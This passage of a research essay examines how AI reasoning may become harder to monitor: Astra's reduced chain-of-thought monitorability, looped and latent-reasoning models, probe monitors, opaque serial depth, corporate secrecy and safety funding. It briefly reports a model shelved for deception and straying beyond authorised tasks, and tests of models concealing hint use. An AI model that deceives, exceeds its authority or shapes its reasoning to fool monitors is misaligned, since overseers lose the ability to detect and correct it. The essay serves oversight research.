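Pachocki responded that he wanted to prevent "a race into unmonitorability kicked off by confused reporting". He said the depth of computation in OpenAI's current frontier models, including Astra, was within a factor of two of GPT-4's. If so, Astra still has to write down much of its reasoning on hard problems. Pachocki neither confirmed nor denied that Astra used recurrent depth, and a model could also reach twice GPT-4's depth by adding ordinary layers. He conceded that monitorability was "trending in a negative direction", for reasons he said didn't depend on changes in architecture.

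Some critics weren't satisfied, because they objected to the precedent as much as to the amount of looping. Hashim reports that they think no company should weaken monitorability at all to improve performance. Once one does, its rivals can say they are only going a little further. Pachocki had a similar worry about a race, although he blamed the reporting for it.

OpenAI released Astra on 3 September. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports a "substantial decrease" in chain-of-thought monitorability compared with earlier models. In the standard tests, most of the decrease came from Astra's shorter reasoning, which left out evidence the monitor needed. When Astra wrote longer reasoning, the gap with the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, mostly closed.

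Two other results suggest why readable reasoning might stop working. Astra could do much longer tasks without writing any reasoning. Tests by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) suggested a roughly tenfold increase in task length, measured by how long a person would need. Astra was also much better at following instructions about the form of its reasoning, such as using only lowercase letters. In chains of thought of about 1,000 tokens, it succeeded 60.9% of the time, compared with 16.1% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 1.7% for the older GPT-5.5 Thinking. OpenAI treats this as a warning sign because a model that can control how its reasoning looks might be able to make it misleading.

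OpenAI found no evidence that Astra could conceal long, complex reasoning inside unrelated text, so monitoring should still work for misbehavior that requires such reasoning. Astra also did better than its predecessor on tests of whether it respected safety and security limits, which OpenAI gave as its reason for releasing the model despite the loss of monitorability. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), the company also began monitoring all public use of Astra that involved tools, at "significant compute cost".

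Raschka defended recurrent depth by arguing that better models need less text because they make fewer false starts. The smaller GPT-5.6 Luna writes about 80% more tokens than GPT-5.6 Sol for similar performance, and Raschka doubts that anyone considers Sol much less interpretable for that reason. This is a good argument against blaming recurrent depth for every short chain of thought, but OpenAI's own tests show that shorter reasoning is generally harder to monitor, whatever made it short.

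In the system card, OpenAI says it is "quite confident" that architecture changes weren't specifically responsible for Astra's greater control over its reasoning. It doesn't say the same about the growth in what Astra could do without written reasoning, where one would expect extra depth to help. Pachocki's factor of two doesn't settle the matter either, because a limit on depth is useful only if it limits what a model can do without text, and that ability had grown about tenfold.

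### What makes reasoning harder to monitor

On 10 November, OpenAI published a fuller explanation, *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026). It measured monitorability indirectly, by how much a model can do without a chain of thought and how well it can control one. Some architecture changes improved reasoning without text, as the critics had feared, but so did better pretraining. Reinforcement learning and training on text written by other models could increase a model's control over its chain of thought.

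The measure of pretraining was perplexity, which is closely related to loss. A model with a perplexity of 10 is, on average, as unsure about the next token as if it were choosing among 10 equally likely options. Models with lower perplexity predict better, and they also tended to be better at reasoning without text. In a 2026 post, *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, draganover gathers further evidence of this correlation and urges all frontier developers to publish their models' perplexity.

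OpenAI concluded that more intelligent models will be harder to monitor through their chains of thought, though it acknowledged that its two measures are imperfect proxies for monitorability. If the conclusion holds, resisting new architectures would not be enough to keep reasoning readable. Developers would also have to stop improving pretraining, a step that none of the norms includes.

Path dependence may not protect readable reasoning. If heavy investment in reasoning models makes them need less text, developers can lose readable reasoning without ever deciding to switch paradigms.

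Other evidence points to a broad decline. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2 December 2026) reported that several properties that make AI systems monitorable were weakening in the institute's tests of unreleased models. The problem extends beyond OpenAI and predates Astra. Cheng points out that Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro could control its chain of thought better than any current model, but that nobody knew this when it came out because the relevant test didn't yet exist.

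### Is hidden reasoning always harder to monitor?

Wang and colleagues tested looped models directly. They gave each model a question with either a user's correct guess at the answer or some other helpful information. They then checked whether a monitor could tell from the chain of thought that the model had relied on this help.

A model might have answered correctly without help, so the researchers first estimated how many of its correct answers the hint had caused. Suppose a model answers 60% of questions correctly without a hint and 80% with one. The hint accounts for at least 20 of every 80 correct answers, or 25%. If the monitor detects reliance on the hint in 20% of the correct answers, the monitorability score is 20% divided by 25%, or 80%. Scores can't exceed 100%.

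The clearest evidence against looping came from Ouro-1.4B-Thinking, which normally uses four loops. Researchers ran it with up to eight loops and told it to conceal its use of a hint.

| Subject | Score with 4 loops | Score with 8 loops |
|---|---|---|
| Logic | 77.9% | 41.8% |
| Science | 40.8% | 23.6% |
| Engineering | 54.4% | 43.6% |

Scores on the other five tasks stayed fairly steady. Wang and colleagues also compared looped models with ordinary ones of similar size or depth and found no sign that the looped models were systematically less monitorable. That comparison is less reliable because the models also differed in their training data and methods. Extra loops appear to reduce monitorability in some situations, but a looped design doesn't guarantee poor monitorability.

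Ferreira, Aziz and Titov (2026), in *Does Out-of-Sight Equal Out-of-Mind in CoT Monitorability?*, studied models that replace the written reasoning with internal numbers altogether. They also tested whether a monitor could detect reliance on a hint. Their most consistent monitor was a probe, a small program trained to recognise the behavior from the numbers inside the model as it gives its answer. Monitoring success depended more on the task and the monitor's level of access to the model's internals than on whether the reasoning was readable.

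Ferreira and colleagues also tried translating the hidden reasoning back into text. A monitor trained on these translations matched the probe on mathematics problems but not on general questions. On unfamiliar data, the monitors still performed well in mathematics but got worse on general questions.

These results suggest that a developer could keep some oversight of a model with hidden reasoning. However, all the models are tiny by frontier standards, and the researchers chose in advance the one behavior the monitors had to detect. A probe needs examples of what it should detect, while a person reading plain English may notice something nobody thought to look for. None of these experiments tests whether a probe could replace that kind of reading.

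Hidden reasoning didn't consistently improve performance at this scale either. On a standard set of school mathematics problems, Ferreira and colleagues' readable model got 61.9% right, compared with about 56% for the two models that reasoned in numbers. On general questions, the readable model did slightly worse. Developers would need better results to have a strong commercial reason to switch to hidden reasoning.

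Lost monitorability may also be partly recoverable. Bakker and Anwar (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, added a training stage that rewarded models for reasoning that was informative about their eventual output. The extra stage improved monitorability in all three models whose reasoning the researchers had deliberately made less monitorable. This is encouraging, but the method trains the chain of thought directly, which the existing norm discourages. A developer that followed the norm too rigidly might rule out one of the better ways to restore monitorability.

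### When should researchers object?

If a new method might make reasoning unreadable, researchers can object before developers adopt it or wait until they can show that it does harm. Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, argued for relying on evidence in the discussion *What is the right way to do a ban on neuralese*, because he thought it would be easier to get a developer to drop a method from its next model once there was clear proof that it damaged monitoring.

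Hubinger proposed that developers agree to use a new model internally only if a demanding test showed that it could not carry out sophisticated sabotage without a monitor catching it. The monitor could use any inspection technique that the developer used in practice. A developer that didn't meet this standard could improve its monitoring or undo whatever had made the model harder to monitor. Hubinger suggested starting with a joint statement instead of a full ban.

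A limit on what models can do undetected would cover every cause of the decline, including better pretraining, which a ban on recurrent depth would not address. It would also let developers use unusual architectures that turn out to be safe, as Ferreira and colleagues' results suggest some might.

Another participant replied that developers would be bad at judging such tests fairly. By the time they had results, many people would have worked hard on the model and the company would badly want to release it. Retraining with a different architecture is extremely expensive, so the company would probably settle for a partial repair. The tests would also cover only the kinds of misbehavior somebody had thought to include.

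The reply also raised the possibility that the evidence would come too late. A new architecture might make little difference at first but make models' ability to reason without text grow faster. Suppose current models can do tasks of up to four minutes this way, and that this limit doubles with each generation under the old design but grows 2.5-fold under the new one. After one generation, the limits are 8 and 10 minutes, a difference that a noisy test could miss. After three, they are 32 and 62.5 minutes. If a generation takes six months, clear evidence would arrive after a year and a half, by which time developers may have built everything around the new design.

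This is a specific form of the Collingridge dilemma, and the person who replied thought the dilemma justified acting as early as possible, while political interest was high. They also suggested combining both approaches, with one commitment on architecture and another on monitorability. But a commitment on architecture needs a workable definition. One commenter thought "neuralese" was too vague for binding rules. Another thought developers could define and ban designs that set no fixed limit on how many steps a model can take without writing anything down. Such a ban would cover the more radical designs but allow a model that loops only twice.

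Astra doesn't fully fit either prediction. Evidence that monitorability had fallen was available by the day of release, not several generations later, but it didn't identify the cause. OpenAI released the model anyway, as the reply implies it would. But later that month OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra after alignment tests, which shows that a company can hold back a model it has already trained. The reported reasons were deception and trouble staying within authorised tasks, not unreadable reasoning.

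The case for objecting early seems strongest when a method has small benefits and would be hard to abandon later. Recurrent depth may meet both conditions, if the saving of 6.8% to 18% is representative. The case is weaker for pretraining, because developers could lose far more by holding it back.

### A window used, a window lost, or luck?

AI reasoning became readable mostly by luck. Models needed somewhere to store intermediate results, and pretraining happened to make them write those results in what looks like English. If the first successful reasoning models had worked in internal numbers, safety researchers would have had to persuade developers to switch to text. Evidence from other technologies suggests that this would have been much harder than persuading them to keep it.

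OpenAI's early decision not to grade chains of thought during training is the best example of people using a paradigm transition to steer research. People inside the company made that choice when few practices were established and it required little sacrifice, and OpenAI has largely kept to it. It is unclear whether OpenAI would have done the same without any concern for safety, since the practice also suited its commercial interests.

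The 2025 paper probably deserves some credit for the testing that followed. OpenAI published its evaluations within five months and later reported Astra's poor results prominently. But several people worked on both the paper and the evaluations, including Pachocki and his OpenAI colleague Bowen Baker. They were influencing their own employer, so the episode is weak evidence that outsiders can steer a transition. The paper came out the same month xAI announced reinforcement learning on the scale of pretraining. If there was a chance to steer research, it didn't end as soon as spending rose, at least for requests this modest.

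The preference for architectures that need readable reasoning was the first norm likely to make developers give up performance, and it seems to have had little effect. OpenAI reportedly adopted recurrent depth within months of the Forum's recommendation, and Zhipu followed in November. OpenAI may have limited the depth of its models to protect monitorability, but Pachocki's statement doesn't establish that. Nanbeige's developers also stopped at two loops, simply because a third added too little to be worthwhile.

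Some opportunity remains, because Astra still needs readable text for its hardest work. But *Astra is hard to monitor* gives very high odds that within a year chain-of-thought monitoring won't be able to do what developers now rely on it to do. The campaign would have a stronger claim to success if a developer gave up a measurable gain in capability to keep reasoning readable. OpenAI has come closest, by promising not to accept further losses of monitorability beyond a certain limit unless it finds new ways to show that its models are safe, though it doesn't specify the limit in the system card.

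## Does secrecy rise when methods change?

Outside researchers learned of the technique reportedly used in Astra from a news story two days before OpenAI released the model, too late to influence its design. If developers disclose least about a method while it is new, outsiders can do little to steer a transition, even if the companies still have choices to make.

The record partly supports the claim that secrecy rises when methods change. OpenAI hid important details of its first reasoning model, o1-preview, and gave competition as one reason. But companies had been growing more secretive since about 2020, and a rival published a working recipe for reasoning models a little over four months after o1-preview's release. It is therefore hard to identify a separate rise in secrecy caused by the transition.

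### What an unpublished idea is worth

An idea for improving AI gives its owner a lead until rivals discover or copy it. Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues report in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) that the compute needed to reach a given level of language-model performance halved about every eight months from 2012 to 2023. At that pace, an idea that makes training 1.2 times as efficient is worth about two months of the field's progress, while a tenfold gain is worth about 27 months. If efficiency instead grows sixfold a year, as Ho and colleagues estimated, the tenfold gain is worth 15 months. Developers therefore have the most to gain from hiding the kind of idea that starts a transition.

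Such ideas are also hard to hide. Many are short enough to pass on in a conversation, and the experts whom Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consulted thought leaks through people were highly feasible even for the least capable adversaries. Selling a product also shows rivals that the idea behind it works. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) compares this to the four-minute mile, because once one company has made a breakthrough, others know it is possible and focus on repeating it.

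Whether a company gains from publishing depends partly on whether it is ahead. In the model from *Universal Dynamics of Punctuated Progress* (2026), competitors who can see the best existing solution improve it quickly in small steps, while those who can't must try to beat it without knowing what it is. A leader that publishes makes itself easier to beat. A company that is behind has less to lose, and outsiders may improve its work for free. So we would expect leaders to hide new methods and followers to publish them, which is roughly what happened with reasoning models.

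### What OpenAI hid about o1

With o1-preview, OpenAI published charts showing that accuracy rose with more reinforcement learning and more time spent thinking. It didn't explain how to do the training, and it showed users a summary of the model's reasoning instead of the full text.

OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) gives three reasons for hiding o1's chain of thought: user experience, competitive advantage, and the option of monitoring it. OpenAI argues that monitoring requires the model to be free to write what it is thinking, so the company can't train the chain of thought to follow its content policies. Without that training, the text may contain things that OpenAI wouldn't want customers to read. Willison, in *Notes on OpenAI's new o1 chain-of-thought models*, took "competitive advantage" to mean stopping other companies from training their models on o1's reasoning. He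 objected to the decision as a developer who builds on these models.

Both motives are believable. The commercial worry was sound, since Nvidia and Microsoft later trained models on reasoning written by other models. The monitoring argument fits OpenAI's practice of not grading chains of thought, but it only justifies hiding the text from customers. Competition better explains why OpenAI also withheld the text from qualified safety researchers and kept quiet about the training method.

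According to Pachocki, OpenAI had its first convincing results in mid-2023, so for more than a year before the release, almost nobody outside the company could have examined the method that would change the field.

### Limits on publishing

In April 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that Google DeepMind had made it harder for its researchers to publish. Its sources were seven current and former DeepMind scientists, according to The Next Web's *DeepMind's new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025). "Strategic" papers about generative AI now had to wait six months, and researchers often had to persuade several colleagues that a paper was worth publishing. One researcher said they couldn't imagine the company releasing the transformer papers today, according to a passage quoted in Slashdot's *DeepMind is Holding Back Release of AI Research* (2025).

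Six months is a long time in a transition. If OpenAI had held back a full paper on o1-preview's method for six months, it would have appeared in March 2025, after five rivals had released their own reasoning models. But the newspaper linked DeepMind's new rules to investors' fear, dating back to ChatGPT, that Google had lost its lead to OpenAI. The rules also cover generative AI in general, so they would apply to an ordinary efficiency gain as well as to a new paradigm.

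The best-known measure of openness fell across the 2024 transition. In *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025) scored companies on 100 indicators, such as whether they disclose their training data, computing power and safety tests. The average score was 37 in October 2023, 58 in May 2024 and 40 in December 2025.

Part of the latest fall may come from changes to the index. Wan and colleagues revised the indicators substantially and added Alibaba, DeepSeek and xAI, and several companies didn't submit the reports that had raised scores in 2024. But some of the decline was real. AI21 Labs, for example, disclosed its training compute in 2024 but not in 2025.

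The pattern across companies doesn't suggest that reasoning models were the cause. Meta lost 29 points while it had no clear reasoning model. Anthropic and Google, which both had one, lost 5 and 6. OpenAI lost 14, and Mistral lost the most, 37. If a new method made companies secretive, Meta should have been among the least affected. Wan and colleagues think the scores mainly reflect how much each company cares about transparency.

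### Models that outsiders can't see

Developers also use new models internally before they announce them. Maheshwari, O'Brien and colleagues report in *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* that Anthropic used Mythos Preview, a model with advanced hacking abilities, internally for at least six weeks before the public heard of it. OpenAI spent six months testing and improving GPT-4 before releasing it in 2023. These two cases don't show that such delays have grown longer, and a long delay can be a sign of care.

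Some researchers expect a more serious gap in future. Of the 20 people interviewed for *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) who gave a clear view on what companies would do with models capable of AI research, half expected companies to keep them internal and a fifth expected a public release. One interviewee pointed out that outsiders would then have less information. A new method could go through several generations inside a company before anyone else could test a model built with it.

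### How quickly secrets get out

The strongest evidence against lasting secrecy is that DeepSeek published R1 and explained how it was trained. The transition led other companies to become more open too. Epoch AI reports that Baidu, which had been committed to closed models, cited DeepSeek as a reason for opening ERNIE 4.5.

Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, have also stayed fairly close to the frontier. Since January 2026, they have trailed the best closed models by an average of four months on Epoch AI's capabilities index. But a downloadable model doesn't come with a full account of how its developer made it. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025) found that models with disclosed training data received over 79% of open-model downloads in 2022 but only 39% in 2025.

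People carry ideas between companies too. *Pathways to AGI* (2026) reports that Anthropic's founders had spent two to four years at OpenAI before leaving, and that the founders of Thinking Machines Lab had averaged three to four. Axios' *AI's talent wars have a loyalty problem* (2026) describes companies repeatedly paying to recruit or keep the same small circle of people. Fortune (2026) reports that 60% of the researchers and advanced engineers who left DeepMind in the previous year went to Anthropic, Meta or OpenAI. The analysts behind that figure suspect that the publishing rules made DeepMind less attractive to researchers. If so, a policy meant to keep ideas from rivals may have led researchers to take some of those ideas to those rivals.

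Competent outsiders can also rebuild a method from limited information. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's system for predicting protein structures, within seven months of its release. Training on a rival's outputs helps Chinese companies follow American ones, but Toner (2026) testified to the US Senate that several other factors matter at least as much, including inventions by the Chinese companies' own scientists.

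Researchers disagree about how much remains secret. Redwood Research's *How useful is the information you get* argues that AI companies don't have many important technical secrets, because open-weight models stay close behind despite less compute and worse data. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) agrees that compute explains most progress at the frontier, but finds that a meaningful part of the efficiency gains belongs to individual companies and may spread more slowly than people assume. Companies can therefore have real secrets that are too small to decide who leads.

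### A jump or a slow decline?

At each of the last four transitions, the company most closely associated with the new method disclosed less about it than its predecessor had.

| Transition | What the company disclosed about the method |
|---|---|
| Transformer, 2017 | Google published the design |
| Scaled pretraining, 2020 | OpenAI published a paper on GPT-3 but kept the model's weights |
| Reasoning models, 2024 | OpenAI published results and scaling charts, but hid the full reasoning and the training recipe |
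| Latent reasoning, 2026 | OpenAI neither confirmed nor denied using it |

Openness seems to have declined steadily rather than falling at each transition. *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025) dates the change to GPT-3, after which OpenAI and much of the industry kept weights closed and training procedures secret. Showing that transitions add to the secrecy would require evidence that companies opened up again in the quieter years between them, and there is little sign of that before 2024.

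Conference papers also point to a slow change. *The Shift Toward Open and Reproducible AI Research* (Coakley, Snelleman et al., 2026) used language models to examine 56,800 papers published at five leading conferences from 2014 to 2024. The share of experimental papers with at least one industry author peaked between 2018 and 2021 and then fell, well before o1. Of all experimental papers, the share with open code rose from 13% to 69%, and since 2018 industry papers have often documented their methods better than academic ones. Coakley and colleagues suggest that companies may now share code mainly when it no longer gives them an edge. If so, published research can become more open even as companies stop publishing their most valuable ideas.

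Companies have become more open about the safety effects of new methods. In 2026, OpenAI told the public far more about how hard Astra was to monitor than about what was inside it. Information about a method's effects may be more useful for steering research than details of its design, provided it arrives before the design is fixed.

### Who is kept out

Secrecy makes steering harder because nobody can study or object to a method they haven't heard of. The paper that campaigned for readable reasoning came out about two years after OpenAI's first convincing results. Contributors who worked at OpenAI could have raised concerns earlier, but academics could not.

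The case for secrecy is that some developers are less careful than others. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) argues that governments and companies may need to restrict publication of high-risk algorithmic ideas, because these could let malicious actors train powerful models with fewer resources. Even a short delay can help. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* estimates that open-weight models trail the best closed models in hacking abilities by six to seven months, which gives defenders that long to use the closed models before anyone can download an equivalent.

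With o1, however, secrecy hindered critics more than competitors. DeepSeek had chips, a strong pretrained model and skilled staff, and it released its own version in 69 days. A university safety group had none of these and could only read summaries. OpenAI had also announced that the method worked, which was perhaps the most useful thing a rival could learn. To slow the spread of a method, a company would have to hide that the method existed, which would mean not releasing the product.

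Stronger protection would make theft harder, but it would also leave fewer employees able to notice a problem and object to it. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues recommend dividing up information so that few people know the whole of an important idea. At the two highest of their five security levels, a company might restrict its researchers' travel and communication. Weaker internal scrutiny would matter because most of the successful steering of reasoning models came from employees.

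### Reporting the danger without the recipe

A company could avoid some of this conflict by disclosing how a design affects oversight without explaining how to build it. For example, it might report the design's opaque serial depth, which *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026) defines as the length of the longest computation a model can do without passing through an interpretable step, such as written reasoning.

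Redwood Research's *An operationalization of opaque serial depth* turns this into a number. It imagines the model as a network of tiny operations, each combining two values into one, and counts the longest chain between pieces of text. For a standard transformer, the depth is roughly:

Depth = layers × (4 × log₂ width + log₂ text length + 17)

Width is how many numbers the model uses to represent each token. The logarithms appear because adding numbers in pairs halves the list each round, so adding 8,192 numbers takes 13 rounds. For a model with 60 layers, a width of 8,192 and room for 131,072 tokens, the bracket is 52 + 17 + 17 = 86, so the depth is 60 × 86 = 5,160.

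| Design | Opaque serial depth |
|---|---|
| The ordinary 60-layer model | 5,160 |
| The same model, writing a longer chain of thought | 5,160 |
| All 60 layers run twice | 10,320 |
| Internal numbers passed along for 1,000 steps without text | 5,160,000 |

No open-weight model that reasons in text scores above 17,000 on this measure, and Redwood Research would be surprised if any closed one scored more than twice that. The measure clearly separates radical designs from current ones. A model that loops twice stands out less, though Redwood Research says even a doubling is equivalent to years of growth under the usual approach.

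The measure doesn't show whether a model's text has become misleading or illegible, and it wouldn't detect the improvements in pretraining that also help models reason without text. It also gives DeepSeek-V4-Pro a high score that Redwood Research attributes to a flaw in the definition. But a company can calculate depth from a design before training begins, when the design is still easy to change.

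On 10 September 2026, a week after Astra's release, Redwood Research's *Proposal for tracking the effects of architecture on monitorability* asked companies to report the depth of all their general-purpose models, including internal prototypes, that are at least as capable as the best public models of six months earlier. Outside evaluators would verify the figures. They could avoid seeing the design by interviewing staff and giving them a way to report false claims. Companies would also share their evidence on monitorability regularly, perhaps every six months. They would publish a policy on how they weigh monitorability against performance and say roughly how much they were investing in the riskier designs.

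Redwood Research accepts that this would disclose some intellectual property. It could also spread the technique, because rivals who read that a leading company had a model with unusual depth would learn that the approach was worth trying, just as they did from o1's charts. The proposal makes most sense if rivals would find out soon anyway, as they did with reasoning models.

### What three developers report now

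Davies and Bearman (2026), in *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, audited what Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had published by mid-October 2026. They looked for five kinds of information:

- whether qualified outsiders can read the raw reasoning and check relevant details of the design;
- how easily a person can follow the reasoning;
- whether it reflects what the model actually computed;
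- how much harmful behavior gets past the company's monitors;
- how much better monitors do with the reasoning than with the model's actions alone.

All three companies gave full information only on the last item and partial information on the other four. They also used different tests, so nobody can tell from their reports whose models are easiest to monitor. OpenAI was the first to include the last item in a standard release document, the one for GPT-5.4 Thinking.

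In a pilot study, several companies gave METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, access to their models' raw reasoning. Anthropic has said it would generally try to give outside evaluators details of a model's architecture that are highly relevant to risk, but that such details could easily leak.

Davies and Bearman mostly chose measures of how well monitoring works, and avoided asking what might have weakened it, because companies guard their training methods closely. This makes their list easier to adopt during a transition, when those methods are most valuable. But the reports could then show that monitoring had become less effective without showing why. Davies and Bearman argue that shared reporting would reassure each company that its rivals were also protecting monitorability, but they acknowledge that OpenAI released Astra despite the bad publicity about its results.

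### What the law requires

Legal duties do little to make developers' methods public. The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to document the architecture, training methods and main design choices, and to give this information to regulators on request, but the public doesn't see it. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework, and a report on each new frontier model by the time they release it. They must also regularly send state officials summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use. New York's RAISE Act is broadly similar. Neither state requires a developer to tell the public which architecture it has chosen.

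The table shows what each measure would probably have disclosed about o1 and Astra if it had been in force at the time.

| Measure | o1, September 2024 | Astra, September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Reports of opaque serial depth | Nothing unusual, since o1 reasons in text | Any large rise in depth, possibly months before release |
| The five kinds of monitoring information | Raw reasoning for qualified researchers, around release | The loss of monitorability, on release day |
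| EU documentation | The training method, to regulators who asked | The architecture, to regulators who asked |
| California's rules | A public risk report at release | A public risk report at release, and earlier risk summaries for officials |

Only the depth reports could have given the public an early warning about Astra's design, and even they might have come too late. If a company reports every six months and uses a model internally for six weeks before announcing it, the chance that a report falls within those weeks is about one in four. Counting earlier prototypes would raise that chance, as would an extra review whenever a new method sharply increases a model's depth, which Redwood Research suggests as a possibility.

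The public would not have learned from any of these measures in 2023 that OpenAI was training models to reason at length in text. Redwood Research's proposal is designed to detect a danger that researchers already recognise. The next important method may change something that nobody has thought to measure, and a company could then comply with every rule without the public learning of the change.

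## Can outside money and norms reach the firms that decide?

Outsiders who hear about a new method in time may still lack the resources to affect it. A few companies choose how to build frontier models, and they spend far more than charities and governments spend on AI safety. If influence depends on money, a transition gives outsiders little extra influence.

The gap is probably more than 150 to 1. Outsiders may still have influence, because ideas account for much of AI's recent progress and some cost little to test. But outsiders need a developer's computers to test a method at full scale, so they eventually have to persuade a developer. The best-known safety method that developers have adopted, reinforcement learning from human feedback, succeeded because it made AI products better. It also helped start the commercial race that many safety researchers now worry about.

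### How big the gap is

OpenAI's costs were $34 billion in 2025, according to audited accounts reported by Zitron (2026) in *OpenAI Losses Increased Nearly 8X in 2025, With Spending Hitting $34 Billion*. Of that, $19.2 billion went to research and development and $5.7 billion to sales and marketing, according to 杨 (2026) in *OpenAI财务数据*.

Spending has since risen steeply. OpenAI expects to burn $45 billion in cash in 2026 on revenue of $35 billion, which implies spending of about $80 billion. Dina (2026), in *OpenAI expects $45bn cash burn, says ‘enterprise run rate doubled’*, also reports third-quarter revenue of $10 billion and an operating loss of about $13.5 billion, so costs were about $23.5 billion. Anthropic's operating expenses in the same quarter were $17.5 billion, up from $10.6 billion the quarter before, according to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped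 in the third quarter*. Together the two companies were spending at an annual rate of about $164 billion. Spending by Google, Meta and xAI would add to that.

Outside funding for AI safety is harder to total. Philanthropists probably gave a little over $100 million for AI safety research in 2024. The UK's AI Security Institute, one of the largest public bodies in the field, has had a budget of about £66 million (nearly $90 million) a year. Together these come to roughly $200 million, excluding smaller public programmes. Funding has grown since then, so the table also shows the ratio in case it has grown fivefold, to $1 billion.

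| Developer spending | Ratio to $200 million | Ratio to $1 billion |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's research and development, 2025 ($19.2 billion) | 96 to 1 | 19 to 1 |
| All of OpenAI's costs, 2025 ($34 billion) | 170 to 1 | 34 to 1 |
| OpenAI and Anthropic, yearly rate in late 2026 ($164 billion) | 820 to 1 | 164 to 1 |

The ratio of 164 to 1 is a cautious estimate for late 2026. The developers' figures overstate research spending because they include the cost of serving customers and paying staff in shares. They also include the companies' own safety work.

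The gap could narrow, but largely with money from the AI companies themselves. Alexander Berger, who runs Coefficient Giving, a foundation that funds AI safety research, expects AI wealth to add about $40 billion a year to American philanthropy if Anthropic and OpenAI both go public (Stan 2026, *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*). That figure covers every cause, but if 5% went to AI safety, the extra $2 billion would bring the ratio down to between 55 and 75 to 1 at current spending.

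Anthropic went public in November, but OpenAI has postponed its listing. Donors whose wealth is in AI shares may have to cut their giving if those shares fall. In *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, Chen (2026) asks how likely the leading companies are to lose around 80% of their value within two years. One respondent cited an estimate of 10% and thought the true figure might be higher. Stan says independent scrutiny of AI increasingly depends on the value of the companies it examines.

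### Would developers adopt a safer method anyway?

More money wouldn't help if developers had no reason to use the research it funded. In a 2025 online discussion, the researcher Abram Demski proposed building safer alternatives to current generative AI, so that developers who saw warning signs would have something to switch to. These could range from small changes in existing models to an entirely new theory. Ryan Greenblatt replied that it seemed really hard to make such an alternative competitive enough, and that other plans were more likely to work. He expected it to be very difficult to steer the successors of current methods toward something quite different and safer, though he wasn't predicting that current methods would last.

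Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel, another participant, generalized the objection. When a technology harms the public but benefits its users, people can reduce the harm, add safeguards, or regulate or ban the technology. They can also steer, which means developing a harmless but slightly less competitive substitute that works on different principles. Gietelink Oldenziel thinks that people like steering partly because it is socially attractive, and that they overrate how much control individuals, governments or society as a whole have over which technology wins.

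When a safer technology does win, Gietelink Oldenziel usually credits the market. People developed plastic billiard balls partly to save elephants from the ivory trade, but plastic caught on because it was far cheaper.

Other participants raised several objections.

- Governments routinely require safety features that make products less competitive. A developer might adopt a safer method because the law demanded it, if governments took the danger seriously and a substitute was ready in time.
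- Safety and usefulness don't always conflict. Early industrial chemists had only one or two explosives, and desperate armies used them even if they were unstable. Later chemists found explosives that were both stable and effective. The person who made this comparison added that AI may not allow the same trial and error, because one bad enough failure could leave no second chance.
- People know roughly how much an AI experiment of a given size costs, so supporters of an alternative can work out how much they need to raise.
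- Unfinished research could still be useful, because future AI systems might complete it. But one participant thought a nearly finished alternative with committed supporters was worth much more than a set of ideas.

They also disagreed about whether renewable energy is a successful example of steering. One participant concluded that steering can work, but agreed that the same effort usually achieves more through safeguards or regulation.

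The disagreement depends heavily on what "slightly less competitive" means. In Acemoglu and colleagues' climate model, even a small technical lead is much harder to overcome when customers switch very readily between products. A firm with a small disadvantage may therefore survive where customers are loyal but fail where they always move to the best model.

The objection is also much stronger against replacing a whole paradigm than against adjusting one. Greenblatt himself backed the 2025 request to keep reasoning readable, which required little of developers.

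### What a good idea is worth

The spending ratio may not be decisive, because progress may not depend mainly on the size of a budget. In December 2026 Kaplan wrote that better algorithms had contributed more than extra compute to the growth in model capabilities in recent years. Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some of the most capable, with fewer than 10^26 calculations each. According to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), Anthropic clarified that this total includes reinforcement learning. A commenter there pointed out that the company's largest models could still have used more, since the figure covers only "most" of the models.

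Kaplan's comparisons also suggest how much a new method can achieve without better pretraining. Three versions of Claude Sonnet (3.5, 3.6 and 3.7) had almost the same pretraining loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's index of capabilities, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's*. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 did better in pretraining than the reasoning model o3 but scored 137 to o3's 149. The comparison is rough because the evaluations used different settings.

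OpenAI's pretraining figures fit this account. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that they barely changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, apart from the larger GPT-4.5. Nearly all of OpenAI's progress over that time therefore came from post-training and the move to reasoning models. A small outside group could have a large effect if it found an idea that important.

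Finding such an idea still takes compute, however, and Kaplan considers compute perhaps the most important resource for AI research. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a simple model, originally Greenblatt's, to show how the two combine:

Rate of software progress ∝ (research labour)^0.55 × (research compute)^0.45

A group with as many researchers as a frontier developer but 1% of its compute would progress at about 13% of the developer's speed (0.01^0.45). If it also had only a tenth as many researchers, it would progress at about 3.5% of that speed. The model describes average progress, so a small group could still have one excellent idea, but without running experiments its researchers may not be able to tell which idea that is.

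### What outsiders can test

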